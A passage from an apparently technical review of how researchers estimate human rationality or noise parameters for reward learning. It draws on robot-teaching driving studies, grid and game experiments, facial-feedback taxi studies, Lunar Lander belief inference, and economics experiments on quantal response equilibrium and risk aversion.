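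MAVERIC has no planner to supply correct answers, and it is designed to preserve a person's driving style. If a driver follows too closely because she misjudges distances, MAVERIC copies the mistake. MIND MELD, on the other hand, would correct a participant's wide turns even if she preferred them. In both cases, the researchers decided before collecting data whether to treat habits as errors or preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that the behaviour alone could not have shown which they were. Estimates of drivers' rationality from ordinary road traffic have the same problem.

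Copying a person's driving is not a safe default either. Schrum cites research in which people wanted a self-driving car to drive more cautiously than they do. She therefore made MAVERIC's aggressiveness adjustable while keeping the rest of a person's style. As future work on MIND MELD, she suggests that the robot ask people what they intended, correct their errors and leave their preferences alone.

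### Coaching people instead of correcting them

Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay (2023), in *Reciprocal MIND MELD*, used the same measurements to tell people about their errors. They were concerned that if a robot corrects for a teacher's bad habits without telling her, she will keep them and have trouble teaching another robot that cannot correct for them.

Their version adds a part to the network that ties the style numbers to the two known tendencies: turning too far or too little, and steering late or early. Distances on the learned scales then correlate with the size of the errors at .84 and .93. The program compares a participant with the 76 people from the earlier study. If she is not among the best quarter, it gives her feedback, for example that she is slightly over-correcting and should turn the wheel a bit less.

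The three experiments, which Schrum's thesis describes in detail, also give evidence on whether a person's style stays constant. In the first experiment, 27 people in three groups did the calibration runs four times. One group received helpful advice about how far to turn the wheel, another received advice designed to make them worse, and the third received none. On the network's scale, the group with helpful advice moved 0.33 closer to perfect steering, the group with harmful advice moved 0.30 further away, and the group with no advice moved by 0.01 on average.

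Without advice, people's errors hardly changed on average over four rounds, which supports measuring them once and relying on the result within a session. But the group had only nine members, and the individual changes had a standard deviation of 0.2, which is not small compared with the effect of the advice. In the other two groups, a few spoken sentences of advice changed people's style enough to make a calibration out of date.

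People who learned to turn the wheel by the right amount became worse at timing, while those given harmful advice about the amount improved their timing. A researcher who measures only one kind of error could therefore record progress even though the person's feedback is no better overall.

In the second experiment, with 39 people and five rounds, advice on both errors at once produced more improvement than no advice. Advice on only the worse error did not differ significantly from either of the other conditions.

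Once a person's style starts to change, the program has to keep measuring it, but repeating the calibration runs takes too long. For the third experiment, Schrum and colleagues therefore trained a second network to estimate a person's current style from her latest demonstrations, her earlier styles and the advice she had received. This network does not need the best steering for the new demonstrations, because features such as how fast and how far she turns the wheel contain some information about her errors.

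Sixty people calibrated once and then taught the car with six demonstrations in each of three new environments. The study compared people who received advice based on the new network's estimates with an equal number who received none. By the third environment, the advised participants' cars finished closer to the goal (p = .045). When everyone repeated the calibration runs at the end, the advised participants had improved more in how far they turned the wheel, but not significantly more in their timing.

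Estimating errors without right answers would be valuable well beyond coaching, because the need for right answers is the main difficulty in calibration. This experiment achieved it only to a limited extent, as the estimated errors correlated at just .23 with the car's final distance from the goal. The network also depended on earlier calibration. Schrum and colleagues trained it on the first two experiments, which together contained about 300 rounds of calibration runs with known best steering, and each participant's estimates started from her own calibration. The network can therefore update a calibration, but it still needs an initial one.

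### From cars to other machines

MIND MELD, its coaching version and MAVERIC all ran in driving simulators. The method would suit few other machines if each one needed a new group of 76 people and its own set of solved tasks. Schrum proposes having the same people calibrate on two machines, such as a car and a robot arm with seven joints. A program would then learn to convert a person's style on one into her style on the other, accounting for factors such as her experience with video games. Someone who had calibrated only in the car could also teach the arm.

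For household robots, Schrum and colleagues envision calibration with a few simple jobs, such as picking up a block or pushing it across a table, before the owner teaches the robot to clean. A planner can work out the best way to push a block, so nobody has to define the best way to clean a house. The plan relies on people making the same kinds of mistakes in the simple jobs as in cleaning. That assumption is stronger than the one that held in the simulator, because a robot arm moves in more ways than a steering wheel and may lead people to make errors that have no counterpart in driving.

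## Human participants in games and robot tasks with an assigned reward

In the MIND MELD experiments, participants steered towards the same goal in calibration and in teaching. A researcher can check whether a measured β still holds when the goal changes by assigning people several rewards, fitting β on some and testing it on another. Ghosal and colleagues did this with seven people, on the same kind of coloured grid they used in their simulations.

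### Seven people on a coloured grid

The participants were 21 to 58 years old, with a mean age of 28. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned rewards. Reaching the goal in the corner earned 250 points on top of those for the colours, and a run was limited to 25 steps. Crossing the grid from the opposite corner takes 18 moves, which leaves seven for detours over valuable colours.

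Ghosal and colleagues made the demonstrations hard on purpose. Participants steered a marker with the arrow keys while the program advanced six steps a second, so a run took about four seconds. If a participant pressed no key during a step, the marker kept moving in its last direction. Participants could study the reward and the starting position for as long as they liked before each run, and practise freely before the study began.

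Comparisons were much easier. Participants had unlimited time and saw both routes drawn on the grid, with a count of each route's steps on each colour. They could work out the better route by arithmetic.

For each person, the researchers held back one reward and fitted β to the 20 demonstrations and 20 comparisons the person had given for the other four. The program then had to learn the fifth reward from the person's feedback, once with the fitted values and once with a default β of 1. The researchers repeated this with each of the five rewards held back, so seven people provided 35 trials.

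The program learned from demonstrations alone, from comparisons alone, and from whichever feedback it expected to be most informative. Participants had given all their responses in a fixed order, so in the last condition it presumably chose among recorded responses instead of asking new questions. Ghosal and colleagues compared the fitted and default versions with paired t-tests:

| Feedback used to learn the fifth reward | p-value of the difference |
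|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 0.02 |
| Comparisons | 0.34 |
| Chosen by the program from both | 0.0001 |

Fitting β helped with demonstrations and with actively chosen feedback. It made no detectable difference with comparisons, which participants answered almost perfectly. A default β of 1 was probably too low for those answers, but underestimating β had also done little harm in the simulations.

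The strong result for actively chosen feedback fits the simulations, in which β affected both the choice of questions and the interpretation of answers. With fitted values, the program can rely on unhurried comparisons instead of four seconds of hurried arrow-key input. But the researchers built this contrast into the interface, so their study shows that calibration can detect such a contrast in real people, but not how often one occurs outside the laboratory.

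### What 35 trials from seven people can show

The t-tests treat the 35 trials as independent. But if fitting β helps one participant because she is slow with the arrow keys, it will probably help in all five of her trials. Her trials also share data, since each of her five estimates of β uses four rewards, and any two estimates have three of those rewards in common.

A more cautious test would average each person's five trials and compare the seven averages. The published p-values are enough for a rough reconstruction, in which the correlation is between the benefits of fitting in different trials of the same person:

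| Analysis | Demonstrations | Chosen from both |
|---|---|---|
| 35 independent trials, as published | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| Seven averages, no correlation | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Seven averages, correlation of 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

The result for actively chosen feedback would probably remain statistically significant, but the one for demonstrations might not. Even the published p-value of 0.02 is slightly above the 0.017 threshold that a standard correction for three tests would set.

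The choice of default matters too. Ghosal and colleagues don't report the β values they fitted, so we can't tell how much the participants differed. If all seven were about equally poor at demonstrations, a single lower default would have worked for everyone. The researchers could have checked this by using the average β of the other six participants for each person, much as Schrum corrected people's steering with a stranger's style. Without that comparison, the study is better evidence for measuring β for this interface than for measuring it for each person.

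Every participant gave all 25 demonstrations before the 25 comparisons, so practice or fatigue could also have contributed to the difference between the two. They are unlikely to explain all of it, given how much harder the demonstrations were. Order also matters within each type. Calibration would come first in real use, but here it did so only when the last of a participant's five blocks was the test. When the first block was the test, the program used a β fitted to later, more practised responses. The effect of any steady improvement would therefore partly cancel out over the five trials, which would not happen in real use.

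The 250-point bonus may also have distorted β. Suppose a participant narrowly misses the goal in one run out of 25. Taken alone, that failure rate with 250 points at stake corresponds to a β of about 0.013. At that value, the Boltzmann formula predicts that she will choose the better of two colours that differ by a point only slightly more than half the time, even if she actually steers well among the colours. Ghosal and colleagues don't explain how their analysis treated the bonus.

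Participants earned $20 an hour, with a minimum of $15, regardless of their scores. Experimental economists generally make pay depend on choices, because otherwise only goodwill motivates a participant to pursue the assigned points. If a participant lost interest, the researchers would have fitted a low β because she was bored. This probably had little effect on the comparison between fitted and default values, since a participant who was bored with four rewards was probably bored with the fifth. Her boredom would matter if someone used her β to interpret choices she cared about.

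The study's main limitation is that the fifth reward was also assigned, because the researchers needed to know it to calculate regret. They showed that β can carry over from some assigned rewards to another, within one session and with the same controls, but they did not test whether it carries over to a person's own wishes. To test that, they would need to study a preference participants already had, such as their taste in music, and find another way to check what the program had learned. For example, they could ask participants to choose between its recommendations and those of a program with a default β.

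### Giving people a stake in the score

Researchers can also assign a reward by paying people according to the points earned, so that anyone who wants the money also wants the points. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) did this in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* to learn how people's faces reflect a robot's performance. They hoped a robot could eventually learn from the smiles and frowns of someone who wasn't trying to teach it.

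Seventeen people, mostly computer science students, watched a simulated taxi drive around an 8-by-8 map. Each started with $12 in poker chips and paid $4 to lease the taxi for each of three sessions. The taxi earned them $6 for every passenger, and cost them $1 for hitting a roadblock and $5 for hitting a parked car. At the end they exchanged their chips for a gift card. They also picked their own vehicle, which changed only its appearance, because the researchers thought this would make them care more about how the taxi did. The taxi headed for passengers, roadblocks or parked cars at random, which gave participants many events to react to.

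The researchers told participants only that their reactions were being recorded for research. The researchers knew the reward for each event, so they could label the recordings and train a neural network to predict the reward from facial expressions and head movements. The network received no information about the game, so researchers could in principle apply it to a different task.

The network ranked the three kinds of event better than chance on recordings held out from training (p = 0.0024). The task is hard for people too. Six of the researchers tried to rank the events by watching participants' faces while colour masks hid what the objects were. Five did better than chance on average, but only one result was statistically significant.

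The known rewards also let Cui and colleagues test the assumption, made in several earlier studies, that a smile means approval. They found that smiles were common but had no strong connection with either good or bad events, so a robot that read them as approval would have misinterpreted many of them. Frowns and nods were more informative and could indicate whether an event was good or bad, but single gestures hardly distinguished a loss of $1 from a loss of $5.

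Fourteen of the participants also watched a robot arm sort objects. They earned $2 for each can it put in the recycling bin and lost $1 for anything else. The researchers adapted the network trained on the taxi game and averaged its scores over the participants. The resulting ranking of eight sorting sequences correlated with the ranking by money earned at 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement (p = 0.034). Training with one assigned reward was therefore of some use with another, although the training data came from the same people.

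Paying for the score makes people care about it, but they can still care about other things. A participant may smile at a $5 crash because it is funny, or out of frustration. The study also doesn't show how much the payment mattered. During the pandemic, Cui and colleagues ran a live test at home with ten unpaid friends, in which the taxi adjusted its driving to the viewer's reactions. It earned more than a random driver would in nine of the ten sessions. In seven, the reward it finally rated most probable was one that leads to the best driving. The researchers suspect that the lack of payment made the results worse, but they had no paid group for comparison.

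### False beliefs that look like low rationality

Players can accept an assigned reward, plan sensibly and still do badly because they are wrong about how the game works. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, used known rewards to estimate such mistaken beliefs. Their model of a player is close to the one that Ghosal and colleagues use for demonstrations. Ghosal and colleagues use the true rule for which situation will follow an action and fit β, whereas Reddy and colleagues fix β at 1 and look for the rule that would make the player's actions most probable, which they take to be the rule the player believes.

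The program needs more than one assigned reward to learn what a player believes about the controls. If she always steers towards the same landing site, anything she does is consistent with her believing that every button leads there. With several landing sites, a single set of beliefs has to account for all her flights. Reddy and colleagues write that the method could work with unknown rewards in principle, but that this usually makes the beliefs too difficult to learn in practice. In a simulated grid, a program that estimated rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than one that had first learned the beliefs from known rewards.

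Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to bring a spacecraft down between two flags, placed at one of nine possible landing sites. After some practice, each participant played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without, in an order that varied between participants. Without assistance they often crashed, as if they underestimated gravity. The physics of a slower game best explained their actions.

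When a player pressed a button, the assistance program used the learned physics to work out where she expected the spacecraft to go, then fired whichever thruster would take it there in the real game. With this assistance, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for both). They also switched between thrusters more quickly, making 84 actions a minute instead of 18.

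The players' ratings suggest that they understood the goal but had trouble achieving it. Without assistance, they gave an average of 6.42 out of 7 for understanding how to complete the task, but only 1.92 for having landed between the flags. They also rated their intuitive understanding of the physics above the midpoint of the scale, at 4.58.

Reddy and colleagues did not fit a β, but a simple example shows how a fitted β can conceal a player's false beliefs about the controls. Suppose a player has a β of 3 and the assigned reward makes red tiles worth 1 point more than blue ones. On 95% of moves, she presses the key she thinks leads to red. In a quarter of the grid, the left and right keys are reversed without her knowing, so she lands on red only 5% of the time there. Overall, she lands on red 73% of the time. An observer who attributes her misses to chance will estimate her β at just under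 1.

Suppose she also prefers red by 1 point in the target task, which takes place in the reversed part of the grid, and she lands on blue five times in a row. The observer with the fitted β gives odds of about 130 to 1 that she prefers blue. An observer who knows what she believes about the keys, and that her β is 3, gives odds of more than 3 million to 1 that she prefers red. The first observer mistakes a consistent reasoner with one false belief for a fairly careless person, and infers the wrong preference.

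Reddy and colleagues showed the same failure with simulated players whose keys they had scrambled. A standard method that assumed the players understood the keys could not learn their rewards, but it succeeded once the researchers gave it the players' beliefs about the keys, which had been inferred from known tasks.

A researcher can look for signs of a false belief before settling on a β. Random errors should be spread over all situations with similar stakes, while the player with the reversed keys makes nearly all of hers in one part of the grid. The researcher can also ask a player to compare two recorded flights. If she can tell which is better but flies badly herself, she evidently knows what counts as a good flight, so her low β for demonstrations comes from something else, such as clumsy control or a mistaken idea of the physics.

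It is hard to tell false beliefs about a game's physics from slow reactions. A Lunar Lander player who understands gravity perfectly but reacts a moment late will also fly as if the game were slower. Reddy and colleagues add that people may know the true physics but plan with a simplified version because the full calculation is too demanding. The assistance could help in all three cases, so its success is only indirect evidence that the players held false beliefs. Ghosal and colleagues' sliding-marker study has the same problem, since someone who always turns one step late could be slow to react or wrong about how the marker slides.

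Whatever its cause, the error seems to have been much the same for every player. Reddy and colleagues assisted each player using physics inferred from earlier players, and later confirmed that her own flights implied the same physics. Calibrating once for a whole group may be enough when an error is this widely shared.

### Human studies from 2025 and 2026

A limited search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no human study that fits β to an assigned reward and then uses it to learn another reward, though a wider search might find one. Recent papers that vary β often simulate the human answers. Horter and colleagues, for example, created biased feedback by marking the biased response as preferred in three of every four pairs, and *MAVRL* uses hand-chosen coefficients for its simulated people.

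Researchers still fit this kind of model to people's answers when the right answer is known. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) fits a logit model to people's guesses about which of two bingo cages a sample of balls came from, a problem that Bayes' rule solves exactly. It does this to compare people with ChatGPT, not to learn what people want. The study also found small improvements from the first third of the trials to the last, even though participants received no feedback on their guesses. An estimate of β can therefore change slightly through repetition alone.

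Ratings are noisy as well. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated recordings of a simulated task whose true scores the researchers knew, and often gave different ratings to recordings with similar scores. The rewards learned from their ratings still led to only slightly worse behaviour than rewards learned from simulated ratings.

A more basic problem is that people may not judge a clip by its total reward, although the usual formula for comparisons assumes they do. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, studied this with a driving game in which each move costs 1 point, a coin earns 1 and the goal earns 50. Suppose a participant compares two clips from the same starting point. In clip A, the car makes three moves away from the goal and collects two coins, for a total of −1. In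 clip B, it makes three moves towards the goal and collects nothing, for a total of −3. Clip A has the higher total, but it leaves the car six moves further from the goal than clip B does, so a player who then heads straight there would finish 4 points better off after clip B.

A participant who always prefers B for this reason is pursuing the assigned reward without error. Under the usual formula, each of these choices counts as choosing the worse clip, so her estimated β is 0. As in the false-belief case, a participant who reasons well would get a low β, but here the mistake is the observer's.

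Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's judgements follow a chosen formula. Showing participants the quantities in the formula worked well, and so did training them to apply it. Rewording the question had a less consistent effect. In a follow-up where participants had to apply their training to a new task, the training no longer had any effect for one of the formulas, possibly because it had tired them. The β measured from comparisons therefore depends partly on what participants see on the screen and what they have learned to look for. If the calibration task includes such help and the target task doesn't, the measured β will probably be too high for the target task.

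## Economics experiments that pay people by known payoffs

Economists were assigning rewards to people, in the form of money, long before reward-learning researchers did. A participant earns a known amount for each outcome, and the researcher estimates the noise in her choices from how often she passes up the larger payment. Economists estimate the same coefficient as reward-learning researchers and write it as λ. Their experiments provide evidence on two questions that the studies with games and robots left open: whether payment makes people adopt an assigned reward, and whether a coefficient measured in one task holds in another.

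### What the payment has to achieve

Vernon Smith (1976) set out the theory behind such payments, which he called induced value theory, in *Experimental economics*. Participants will value otherwise worthless tokens if they can exchange them for money, so a researcher can give them almost any preferences by choosing the exchange rates. This works only under certain conditions, which economists still call by the names Smith gave them in later work.

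Nonsatiation means that if two options differ only in how much they pay, and choosing between them takes no effort, a participant takes the one that pays more. She therefore doesn't need to care about coloured tiles, as long as she wants the money.

Saliency means that a participant's pay depends on her choices in a way she understands. A fee for turning up doesn't meet this condition, and neither does the hourly wage in the study by Ghosal and colleagues.

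Dominance means that the payment outweighs a participant's other motives, such as boredom, a dislike of red or sympathy for another participant. It is the hardest condition to check. If working out the better option takes effort she would pay one cent to avoid, and a wrong choice costs her a third of a cent, she will guess. The researcher will then estimate a rationality parameter λ near zero, even though she has fully accepted the assigned reward.

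Even when all three conditions hold, they establish only that $2 is better for her than $1. Estimating λ with the Boltzmann formula also requires knowing how much better. If each extra dollar is worth a little less to her than the one before, a researcher who uses dollars as the reward will misjudge the differences in value. When payoffs depend on chance, ranking options by expected dollars can even get the order wrong, since a person who prefers a sure $2 to a 50% chance of $5 may not be making a mistake.

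### Players who respond to each other's errors

Many economics experiments are games, in which a participant's best choice depends on what others do. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) extends the Boltzmann formula to this case. Each player chooses noisily and correctly anticipates how noisily the others choose. An option's reward is its average payoff given the other players' actual choice probabilities. Those probabilities depend in turn on the player's own, so all of them have to be solved for together. The solution is a quantal response equilibrium. As λ grows without limit, this equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone.

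A game that Jack Ochs ran with 16 people and published in 1995 shows how this works. One player picks Up or Down while the other picks Left or Right. Turocy (2016), in *Doing statistical game theory*, gives the payoffs in 1982 US cents:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | row player 1.11, column player 0 | row player 0, column player 1.11 |
| Down | row player 0, column player 1.11 | row player 0.28, column player 0 |

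In the Nash equilibrium, the row player chooses Up half the time and the column player chooses Left 20% of the time. If λ is instead 1.5 for both players and the column player starts by choosing Left half the time, Up is worth 0.56 cents to the row player on average and Down 0.14 cents. The gap of 0.42, multiplied by 1.5, gives Up a probability of 65%. Right is then worth 0.34 cents more than Left to the column player, who chooses Left only 38% of the time. This makes Up less attractive, so the row player chooses it 59% of the time. Repeating these steps leads to 61% for Up and 41% for Left, where each player's choices are the correct noisy response to the other's.

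If an observer allowed for the row player's errors but assumed that the column player never made any, the observer would expect the column player to choose Left 20% of the time. Up and Down would then be worth the same to the row player, and the observer could not explain with any value of λ why the row player picks Up 61% of the time. A researcher estimating one player's noise in a game therefore also needs to know what that player expects the others to do.

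### How λ changed with experience

McKelvey and Palfrey fitted λ to Ochs's game separately for successive blocks of rounds, and Turocy recomputed the estimates using two methods. The equilibrium method finds the λ whose equilibrium is closest to the observed choices. The payoff method calculates what each option was worth against the opponents' observed choices, then fits λ as if each player faced an ordinary decision.

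| Rounds | Chose Up | Chose Left | λ, equilibrium method | λ, payoff method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 52.7% | 36.6% | 1.85 | 1.01 |
| 17–32 | 57.3% | 39.3% | 1.57 | 1.52 |
| 33–48 | 61.0% | 30.2% | 3.31 | 3.34 |
| 49–52 | 45.5% | 28.5% | practically infinite | 0 |

With a gap of one cent, the equilibrium estimates imply that people would choose the better option 86% of the time in the first block, 83% in the second and 96% in the third. People seem to have become more accurate with practice, though not steadily. A λ estimated from the first 32 rounds would have been about half the value that fitted the next 16.

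In the last block, which has only four rounds, the two methods reach opposite conclusions from the same choices. *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation* (Bland and Turocy, 2024) proves that the payoff method chooses the λ that makes the players' predicted total earnings equal their actual earnings. This helps to explain why the method gives a λ of 0 here. Both sides earned slightly less than they would have by tossing coins against the same opponents, and a λ of 0 is the closest the method can get to matching their earnings. The equilibrium method doesn't use earnings, and by that method the choice frequencies are closer to the Nash equilibrium than to any noisier one. Bland and Turocy warn that the payoff method can be misleading in games like this one, where even perfect players would randomise.

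Sampling error accounts for some of the movement between blocks. Turocy ran 100 simulations in which pairs of players with a true λ of 1.5 played the game 50 times. The equilibrium method was right on average, but individual estimates had a standard deviation of 0.78 and ranged from 0 to 5.2.

The differences between games are harder to attribute to chance. Turocy quotes McKelvey and Palfrey's estimates for two other games, also per 1982 cent, of about 1.3 where each player had four options and about 0.25 where each had five. If two options differ by one cent, these estimates imply choosing the better one 79% of the time in the first game and 56% in the second. The stakes were similar, since winning a round instead of losing it was worth 9 cents in the first game and 11 in the second. But the experiments had different participants and rules, so the fivefold difference could come from the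 people, the game or both.

### Noise that turns out to be caution

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002) suspected in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* that players were pursuing something other than expected money. They designed a game in which each player has a safe option, which pays 160 or 200 cents, and a risky one, which pays 10 or 370 cents. The safe option is Up for the row player and Left for the column player.

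If players care only about average earnings, no amount of noise can make the column player choose Right, the risky option, less than half the time. Suppose she did. The row player would then earn more on average from Down, so he would choose Up less than half the time. But then Right would earn the column player more on average than Left, so she would choose Right at least half the time, which is a contradiction. The argument assumes only that players are more likely to choose better options, and it holds for every λ.

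Sixty-eight people played this game for ten rounds in six sessions. The column players chose the risky option 35% of the time, and less than half the time in every session. So the researchers didn't need to know λ to reject the assumption that money was the reward.

They then let the value of *x* cents be $x^{1-r}$, where a larger *r* means more aversion to risk, and estimated *r* together with the error parameter μ, which is 1/λ:

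| Data | Risk aversion *r* | Error μ | λ = 1/μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ochs's three games | 0.42 | 0.010 | 100 |
| The game with safe and risky options | 0.44 | 0.150 | 6.7 |
| Four games by McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber | 0.43 | 0.042 | 24 |

The estimates of risk aversion are almost identical, but those of λ differ by a factor of 15. Goeree and colleagues suggest that differences in payoff scales, participants and procedures caused the gap in λ. They tried to put the payoffs on a common scale, but there was no obvious way to do this for Ochs's games, where players earned lottery tickets instead of cash. Ochs used tickets so that risk aversion would not matter. A second ticket doubles the chance of winning the prize, so it should be worth as much as the first. The estimate of *r* = 0.42 from his data suggests that risk aversion affected players' choices anyway.

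A group's preferences thus carried over well between these experiments, but its λ did not. This is somewhat reassuring for reward learning, but it holds only because the researchers re-estimated λ each time. If they had reused the λ from one experiment in the others, the error in λ could have distorted their estimate of *r*.

The Boltzmann formula also needs an assumption about the errors. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) showed in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that quantal response equilibrium can fit any behaviour in any such game if the errors can follow any pattern. Suppose one option pays 1 and another pays 2, and a player misjudges the worse option as 2 points better than it is nine times in ten, and as 18 points worse the tenth time. Her errors average zero, yet she picks the worse option 90% of the time. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) reply in *Stochastic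 Game Theory for Social Science* that researchers practically always assume errors that are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, which rules out such cases. With that assumption the theory can fail a test, as it did in the game with safe and risky options. The assumption still has to be true of the participants, and a person who consistently overrates one kind of option violates it.

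### Multiplying the payoffs by four

If λ is a fixed property of a person, she should choose more accurately when more is at stake, and the formula predicts by how much. Suppose she picks the better of two options 73% of the time. If the researcher multiplies both payoffs by four, she should pick it 98% of the time.

McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber tested the effect of larger payoffs in an experiment published in 2000. Eight groups of 12 people at Caltech each played two of four versions of a game like Ochs's, for what works out to 50 rounds per version. In the base version, the row player earned 90 pennies for Up and Left and 10 for Down and Right, and the column player earned 10 for either of the other two combinations. The second version quadrupled the column player's payoffs, and the third quadrupled both players' payoffs. The fourth lowered the base version's 90 pennies to 40.

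They concluded that "the hypothesized payoff magnitude effects are not borne out in our data", as quoted by Goeree and colleagues, whose session averages show how large the discrepancy is. If utility is linear in money, a λ of about 0.55 per penny fits the base version best, and the table shows what the same λ predicts for the other versions. The last column uses Goeree and colleagues' estimates, *r* = 0.43 and μ = 0.042, with utility scaled so that 360 pennies are worth 1.

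| Version | Observed | Predicted, money at face value | Predicted, with risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Up 64%, Left 23% | Up 69%, Left 11% | Up 66%, Left 27% |
| Column player's payoffs × 4 | Up 63%, Left 25% | Up 55%, Left 10% | Up 58%, Left 25% |
| All payoffs × 4 | Up 59%, Left 26% | Up 55%, Left 10% | Up 59%, Left 23% |

If payoffs are taken at face value, a column player with four times as much to gain should react so sharply to a row player who favours Up that the share of Up choices falls from 69% to 55%, but it barely changed. McKelvey and colleagues attributed this to differences between players. Goeree and colleagues argue that risk aversion explains it without such differences. With an *r* of 0.43, four times the money is worth only 2.2 times as much to a player. Quadrupling the stakes should then make the person who was right 73% of the time right 90% of the time,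 rather than the 98% predicted from face-value payoffs.

Risk aversion also changes which choices count as errors. When all payoffs were four times as large, Up was worth 92 pennies on average against the column players' actual choices, and Down was worth 30. A row player who wanted money and never erred would have chosen Up every time, but row players chose it 59% of the time. They look extremely careless if value is proportional to money. If value instead rises as the 0.57th power of money, Up was worth 7.3 and Down 6.1, so much less was at stake.

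The comparison in the table gives the risk-aversion model an advantage, because it has an extra parameter and Goeree and colleagues fitted it to all four games. Even so, its prediction for the second row is off by five points. The data do show that a researcher who treats the payoffs as the reward can estimate a λ that falls as stakes rise, even though a single λ with a curved value of money would fit fairly well.

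Much larger stakes don't remove the difficulty. In the centipede game, two players take turns to end the game or pass, and the pot grows with each pass. For example, the first player can take $4 and leave $1, but after a pass the second can take $8 and leave $2. A first player who reasons backwards from the last turn should take the money at once. Fewer than 10% do so in laboratory experiments. Goeree and colleagues report in their 2018 primer that people took the money earlier when the possible payoffs ran to thousands of dollars, but still usually not at the first opportunity. Passing isn't necessarily an error if the other player is likely to pass as well.

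Raising the stakes can also change what people want. Charles Holt and Susan Laury found that participants became more risk-averse when payoffs were 20, 50 and 90 times as large. An experimenter who pays more so that money will outweigh boredom may therefore change the reward function that the payment was supposed to set. For calibration, it seems safer to match the stakes of the target task, as far as anyone can judge them, than to make the stakes as high as possible.

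### Whether the noise belongs to the person

All these λs describe groups. They show that the average changes with practice and from game to game, but not whether a person who is noisier than others in one task is also noisier in the next, which anyone calibrating individuals needs to know.

Goeree and colleagues came closest to it by giving the players of their safe-and-risky game a second task. Each player made ten choices between a safe lottery, paying 200 or 160 cents, and a risky one, paying 370 or 10, as the chance of the higher prize rose from 10% to 100%. From 800 choices, the researchers estimated an *r* of 0.31, somewhat below the 0.44 from the game. Using this *r* and the error parameter from the lotteries in the equations for the game, they came close to predicting what the players had done.

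This agreement supports carrying over people's attitude to risk from a calibration task to a target task, but it is very little evidence for carrying over their noise, because the prediction hardly depends on λ. With an *r* of 0.31, the column player is predicted to choose the risky option about 41% of the time whether μ is 0.05 or 0.15. The agreement is also only for the group's average, and individuals ranged from risk-seeking to highly risk-averse.

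To test the stability of individual noise, a researcher would measure λ for the same people twice, in two tasks or on two dates, and correlate the results. Such correlations need careful reading, because sampling error alone can make a stable trait look unstable. Suppose people's true λs have a standard deviation of 0.5 and never change, and each estimate has the error of 0.78 that Turocy found with 50 plays. The expected correlation between the two measurements is

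$$\frac{0.5^2}{0.5^2+0.78^2}\approx 0.29.$$

With four times as many plays, the error would roughly halve and the correlation would rise to about 0.62. Even under simple conditions, an estimate from 20 calibration answers has a standard error of about half a unit, so a researcher would learn little from a weak correlation between two short calibration tasks.

A strong correlation can also mislead. An unusually cautious participant will pass up larger average earnings in both tasks. If the researcher treats money as the reward, the participant's λ will come out low both times because of her caution. Estimating *r* and λ together, as Goeree and colleagues did for groups, can separate the two, though it takes more answers from each person.

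The group results do suggest a way to use a calibration task that differs from the target task. Suppose a sample of people have an average λ of 1.3 in calibration and 0.25 in a paid version of the target task. If a new participant has a λ of 2.6 in calibration, twice the average, the researcher would predict twice the average in the target task as well, which is 0.5. This method uses the group averages to convert between tasks and the participant's own score only to place her relative to others. If people's relative positions differ somewhat between the tasks, the prediction should move back towards 0.25, and if their positions are unrelated, 0.25 is the best estimate for everyone.

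## When explicit calibration cannot be applied

Ghosal and colleagues designed their calibration phase to be simple, which made it somewhat less practical. They concede that it may be difficult in some settings to "incept" a reward into a person's head, and they leave the question of how to estimate β in those settings to future work.

Calibration is impossible if nobody knows the right answer or nobody can reach the person. It is wasteful if the estimate takes more resources to get than it is worth. It is misleading if it produces a β that is wrong for the target task. This last outcome is the most dangerous, because the researcher can't tell from the value of β that it is wrong.

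### People who pursue something else

A driver who has braked gently for 20 years may keep doing so after a researcher tells her that only speed earns points. Her habit will then lower her estimated β, even though she is driving exactly as she intends.

Values can interfere in the same way. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023) used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which players prepare meals against the clock. A player can also help another cook by putting onions on a bridge between the two kitchens, and the researchers were interested in this help because they wanted to learn about altruism. If they had instead assigned players the game score as their goal to measure β, they would have counted the same help as a mistake. Suppose a player chooses between cooking and helping 20 times, cooking is worth 1 point more each time, and she deliberately helps five times.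 Her estimated β would be 1.10, the same as for someone who wants only points and errs a quarter of the time.

Calibration is still possible here, but misleading. The researcher can correct for a competing motive she has thought of by estimating its strength together with β, as Goeree and colleagues did with paid players' risk aversion, but any motive she overlooks will still bias her estimate of β.

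Involuntary reactions are harder to calibrate because people cannot produce them on instruction. If a researcher asks a person to frown whenever the taxi loses points, the recording will show how well she follows instructions, not how she naturally frowns. Cui and colleagues avoided this problem by giving people money they could lose. An emergency stop may also be partly a reflex. A passenger who grabs the brake when a lorry swerves towards her probably isn't thinking about points, so an assigned reward is useless for calibrating such reflexes unless something real is at stake.

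### Questions without a known answer

A researcher can add up the points for each route on a grid of coloured tiles, but there is no such way to score two chatbot replies to the question "Is Kanye a good role model?". In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe an annotator who rated the same neutral reply 87 out of 100 on one occasion and 54 on another. They suggest that the reply seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. A researcher would have to decide how a chatbot ought to answer before calling either rating a mistake.

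Sometimes there may be no preference to measure. Another annotator rated the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. If she has no opinion about greetings, her β for such questions is meaningless, because there is no preference for her to act on reliably or unreliably.

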